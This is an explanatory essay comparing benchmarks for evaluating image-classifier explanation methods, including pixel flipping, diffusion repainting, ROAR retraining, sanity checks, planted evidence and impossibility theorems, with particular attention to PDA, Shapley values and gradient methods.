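Pixel flipping measures faithfulness by removing features, so using it to evaluate explanation methods that also remove features is circular. It also requires replacing the removed pixels with other values, and the choice of values can change which method scores best.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ran pixel flipping in 40 ways on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five ways of replacing removed pixels, four numbers of superpixels from 25 to 5,000, and two versions of ResNet-50 that were trained differently. Removing the superpixels with the highest weights first produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods, and removing those with the lowest weights first produced 23. The table shows how the ranks of three methods changed.

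| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content from training photographs | Highest weights | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |
| Content from training photographs | Lowest weights | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Highest weights | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Lowest weights | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |

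Blücher and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to promote a method could pick the version of the test in which it does best.

They trace much of the disagreement to $R$, the average probability when the program removes superpixels in random order. If the replacement badly disturbs the network, the probability collapses whichever features go first, so $R$ is close to zero. Removing the highest weights first can lower the average by at most $R$, so in that case it hardly separates good maps from bad ones. Removing the lowest weights first can raise the average by at most $1-R$, so it separates the maps poorly when $R$ is high.

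Their solution is to run the test in both directions and subtract:

$$\text{score} = A_{\text{lowest first}} - A_{\text{highest first}}$$

The baseline $R$ cancels out, and a random map scores zero on average. If the first map in the example with four patches gives 0.88, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10 in reverse order, its average in that direction is 0.66 and its score is 0.26. With this score, the 40 versions of the test produced only seven rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

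The next table gives the results for ResNet-50 with 25 superpixels. The first test uses the combined score and fills the gaps with a simple inpainting program that extends the surrounding pixels. The second removes the superpixels with the highest weights first, fills the gaps with a diffusion model, and measures the improvement over random removal. "One superpixel kept" is a method related to contextual PDA that adds one superpixel to a photograph from which everything else is missing.

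| Method | Combined score | Highest first, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best replacement listed | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PDA | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| One superpixel kept | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

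Blücher and colleagues conclude that removal methods are significantly more faithful than methods that give weights to single pixels. The table supports this for Shapley values but not for PDA, which did slightly worse than the much faster LRP in both tests. These tests used PDA with 25 large superpixels, so they provide little evidence about PDA with the overlapping ten by ten patches of Zintgraf and colleagues.

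The experiment also indicates how much the circularity matters. Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the test's own replacement and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour, so matching the replacement added 0.07. Even the mismatched version beat LRP. But it still removed the same 25 superpixels as the test, whereas the gradient methods had to average their pixel weights over each superpixel, so it may have kept part of the advantage of resembling the test.

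### Repainting the photograph as a rival class

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* instead tests whether repainting the highest-weighted patches switches the network to its second-highest class. If the network's top two classes for an image are "cockatoo" and then "white wolf", Stable Diffusion repaints the top 10 to 50 per cent of the patches with the prompt "white wolf". The explanation scores only if the network then classifies the image as "white wolf", so a switch to another class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", scores zero.

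When the label switches to the rival class, the program computes a new map for that class. The score is the share of this map's strongest pixels that lie in the repainted area or were already among the strongest for that class in the original photograph. This check is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the switch.

Tests that deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the mean colour all ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks. The repainting test instead favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, a gradient method that also accounts for the network's bias terms. The paper suggests that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels benefit from the out-of-distribution effect in the older tests.

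The paper also measures how far each test separates real explanation methods from a random map, on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best. For VGG, the average distance was 0.55 with repainting, 0.42 with blur, 0.18 with deletion and 0.10 with the mean colour. For a vision transformer, it was 0.57 with repainting and 0.54 with the mean colour, so the new repainting test has little advantage there.

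The repainting test has its own biases, so its ranking may be wrong even where it separates the methods clearly. Its 16 by 16 patches discard SmoothGrad's fine detail but almost nothing from Grad-CAM, whose grid is coarser. The diffusion model also has more room to paint a wolf in a compact region than in scattered patches. Because the score uses a second map from the same explanation method, it partly measures the method's consistency with itself. The test also needs a rival class that Stable Diffusion can draw, which limited it to 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and VGG.

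### Retraining without the features

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different way round the out-of-distribution problem in 2019. In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), the network gets used to the missing features:

1. Compute the weights for every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-weighted pixels from each photograph.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs.
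4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

If the explanation found the informative pixels, removing them should sharply reduce accuracy. Hooker and colleagues found that removing the pixels chosen by many popular methods reduced accuracy no more than removing pixels at random.

Cai and colleagues argue that much of this failure comes from the test. ROAR removes the features with the highest weights first, so features with negative weights, which can be highly informative, stay in the photograph. In the three-class example with scores of 4 for cockatoo, 2 for white wolf and 1 for tabby cat, the cockatoo probability is 0.844. Suppose that removing the bird's body changes the scores to 3.5, 0 and 1, which raises the probability to 0.899. The body raises the cockatoo score, but it raises the wolf score more, so its weight for the cockatoo probability is negative. ROAR would remove the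 head and leave the body, and a retrained network could learn to recognise cockatoos by their bodies. The explanation would then do badly on the test even though the body's negative weight is correct.

Information can leak in other ways. If two features are copies and the original network uses only one, the retrained network can switch to the other when the first is removed. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, for example when it leaves a grey silhouette of a bird.

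Cai and colleagues reverse the test by keeping the highest-weighted features and removing the rest. A faithful explanation should then preserve accuracy. To save computation, they retrain only the network's last layer instead of the whole network, using 10 per cent of the training photographs and 10 per cent of the usual number of training rounds. This makes the test about 100 times faster. Freezing the other layers also keeps the tested network closer to the one the weights are supposed to explain.

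For their final score, they remove features in both directions, ranked by weight in one and by the weight's absolute value in the other, and take the area between the two accuracy curves. The results for ImageNet are:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
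| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

(Expected Gradients is a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines.)

Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet-50 but was barely distinguishable from random on the transformer, possibly because opposing effects cancel along the straight path from the baseline. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the two inputs are equal all along the path, so both derivatives are zero and so are both weights. Shapley values with zeros as replacements are also zero, because each input raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. PDA with the same replacements gives each input a weight of −1, which correctly shows that removing either one alone would raise the output from 0 to 1.

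The ranking for ResNet-50 contradicts the one from Blücher and colleagues, who found Integrated Gradients slightly worse than the plain gradient. Cai and colleagues fill the removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may give it the kind of advantage that Shapley values got from matched replacements. They also defend their test on the grounds that it ranks Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, as theory leads them to expect, but this supports the test only for readers who already accept the theory.

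Neither this comparison nor the repainting test includes PDA. Retraining would take extremely long with PDA because it needs maps for the training photographs. At an estimated 93 seconds per photograph on an H100 processor, mapping ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would take nearly four years. Even the 10 per cent that Cai and colleagues use would take four and a half months. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues find more broadly that evaluation can require prohibitive amounts of computation and still produce conflicting rankings.

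### Wider benchmarks and equal budgets

Some benchmarks cover more methods and settings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares eight methods on six network architectures and four data sets, because earlier studies had used inconsistent settings. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) test methods from all three families (occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT) with ten measures on three sets of satellite and aerial images, because measures designed for ordinary photographs may not suit such images. Only some of the ten measure faithfulness, while the others assess properties such as robustness, simplicity and whether the map highlights the right place.

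A fair comparison for a user with limited time would give every method the same amount of computation. Gu and Tresp, Blücher and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues don't compare PDA with a gradient method this way. Such a comparison would be possible with superpixels. If a program fills each of 25 superpixels once, PDA takes 26 forward passes, and SmoothGrad could use the same computation for 13 noisy copies. With ten by ten patches and ten samples, PDA takes enough computation for thousands of times more noisy copies than SmoothGrad can use. At that scale, the useful comparison is whether PDA's maps are better at all, regardless of computation.

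### Randomising the parameters

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that removes no features. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Randomising the parameters erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing it.

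Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed under the randomisation. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the object, whatever the network has learned about it.

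PDA's weights depend on the network's outputs, so they should change when the parameters do. But a map of their absolute values could still show an object's outline after the parameters are randomised. Randomising them changes the network's derivatives but not how far a pixel is from the value predicted from its neighbours, which can be large at an edge.

Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that ignored the network and drew a new random map every time would pass, because its maps would always differ.

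### Planting the evidence

Researchers who build the data themselves can control which evidence is available to the network. For example, they could put a small square in the corner of every cat photograph and leave it out of all the others. If the trained network stops recognising cats when the square is missing, a faithful map must highlight the square.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use artificial birds built from separate parts. Because a computer draws the pictures, the researchers can leave out a beak or a wing without leaving a hole, and compare the network's output with and without it. This also lets them judge explanations by parts people recognise instead of by pixels.

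Another version joins four photographs of different classes into a mosaic, instead of using artificial objects, and measures how much of the positive weight for a class falls on the photographs that show it. This assumes that the network's evidence for a class comes mostly from photographs with that label, which is likely but not certain.

Planted evidence makes the test more controlled, but the test is still partly circular. The reference values come from removing parts, such as a bird's beak, so they are closest to what PDA measures. Saturation also affects the test. If a bird's beak and tail are each enough to identify its class, a method that gives both a weight of zero agrees with the reference values. An explanation that works on cartoon birds may still fail on photographs, where the evidence is less neatly divided into parts.

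### What weights can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer a model's behaviour from its weights, for instance whether slightly raising a feature would raise the output. They prove that some methods can do no better than guessing. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The weights are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output and a reference output.
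- The method is linear, so that when a model is a sum of simpler models, its weights are the sums of theirs.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with several bends, as neural networks easily are.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. By the theorem, a rule that predicts the model's behaviour from the weights of such a method is, in the worst case, no better than a coin toss. The share of cases the rule gets right when the behaviour is present and the share it gets right when the behaviour is absent then add up to no more than 1.

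An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the input to explain is 0.5. The models $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 1 - x$ both output 0.5 at this input and average 0.5 overall, so completeness requires the weight to be zero for both. Yet raising $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Changing the functions only far from 0.5 can shift their averages, and so give them any other weight, without affecting their slopes at 0.5.

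The theorem doesn't cover PDA, plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, whose weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. But PDA also fails on the example because, with one feature and differences of probability, its weight is the output minus the average output, which is again zero for both models. The plain gradient gives 1 and −1, which is correct for this particular question, but it would be wrong for a larger change that crosses a bend.

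The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that trained networks often behave like its examples. This is a partial defense of Shapley values, but a user who sees only the weights can't tell whether a network is one of the bad cases. A better defense is that Shapley values are meant to divide up the difference between an output and the average rather than predict the effect of a small change, and their division is correct for both $f$ and $g$.

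Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what you want to know, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that question directly. A user who wants to know whether a loan applicant should raise their income can change the income and look at the output. PDA fits this advice when the question is what the network would predict, on average, if a given patch were hidden, but not when the question is about a specific change.

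### Do the maps help people?

The paper on the repainting test also includes a study with 22 people. They saw pairs of maps, one from the method ranked highest by the repainting test and one from the method ranked highest by an older test, and chose the map that better matched the picture and its label. Across 656 answers, they overwhelmingly preferred the maps from the repainting test's top-ranked method. The paper presents this as support for the test's faithfulness as well as its plausibility, but the participants could not know what the network used, so in a picture of a dog on grass they would prefer a map that neatly covered the dog even if the network had relied on the grass.

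In a stricter experiment, people try to predict what the network will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports such experiments with 1,150 participants in three situations: finding a bias in a classifier, working out its strategy on a task too difficult for untrained people, and understanding its mistakes. How much the explanations helped varied widely between situations, so a method's success in one doesn't reliably predict its usefulness in another.

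Neither the study with 22 people nor the earlier one with ten practitioners, who learned to use the weight of evidence, compared PDA maps with gradient maps. Researchers could compare them directly by showing one group PDA maps, a second group gradient maps and a third group only the photographs and labels, then asking all three to predict the network's labels for new photographs with parts missing. This test would favour PDA somewhat, because PDA's weights describe what happens when parts are missing.
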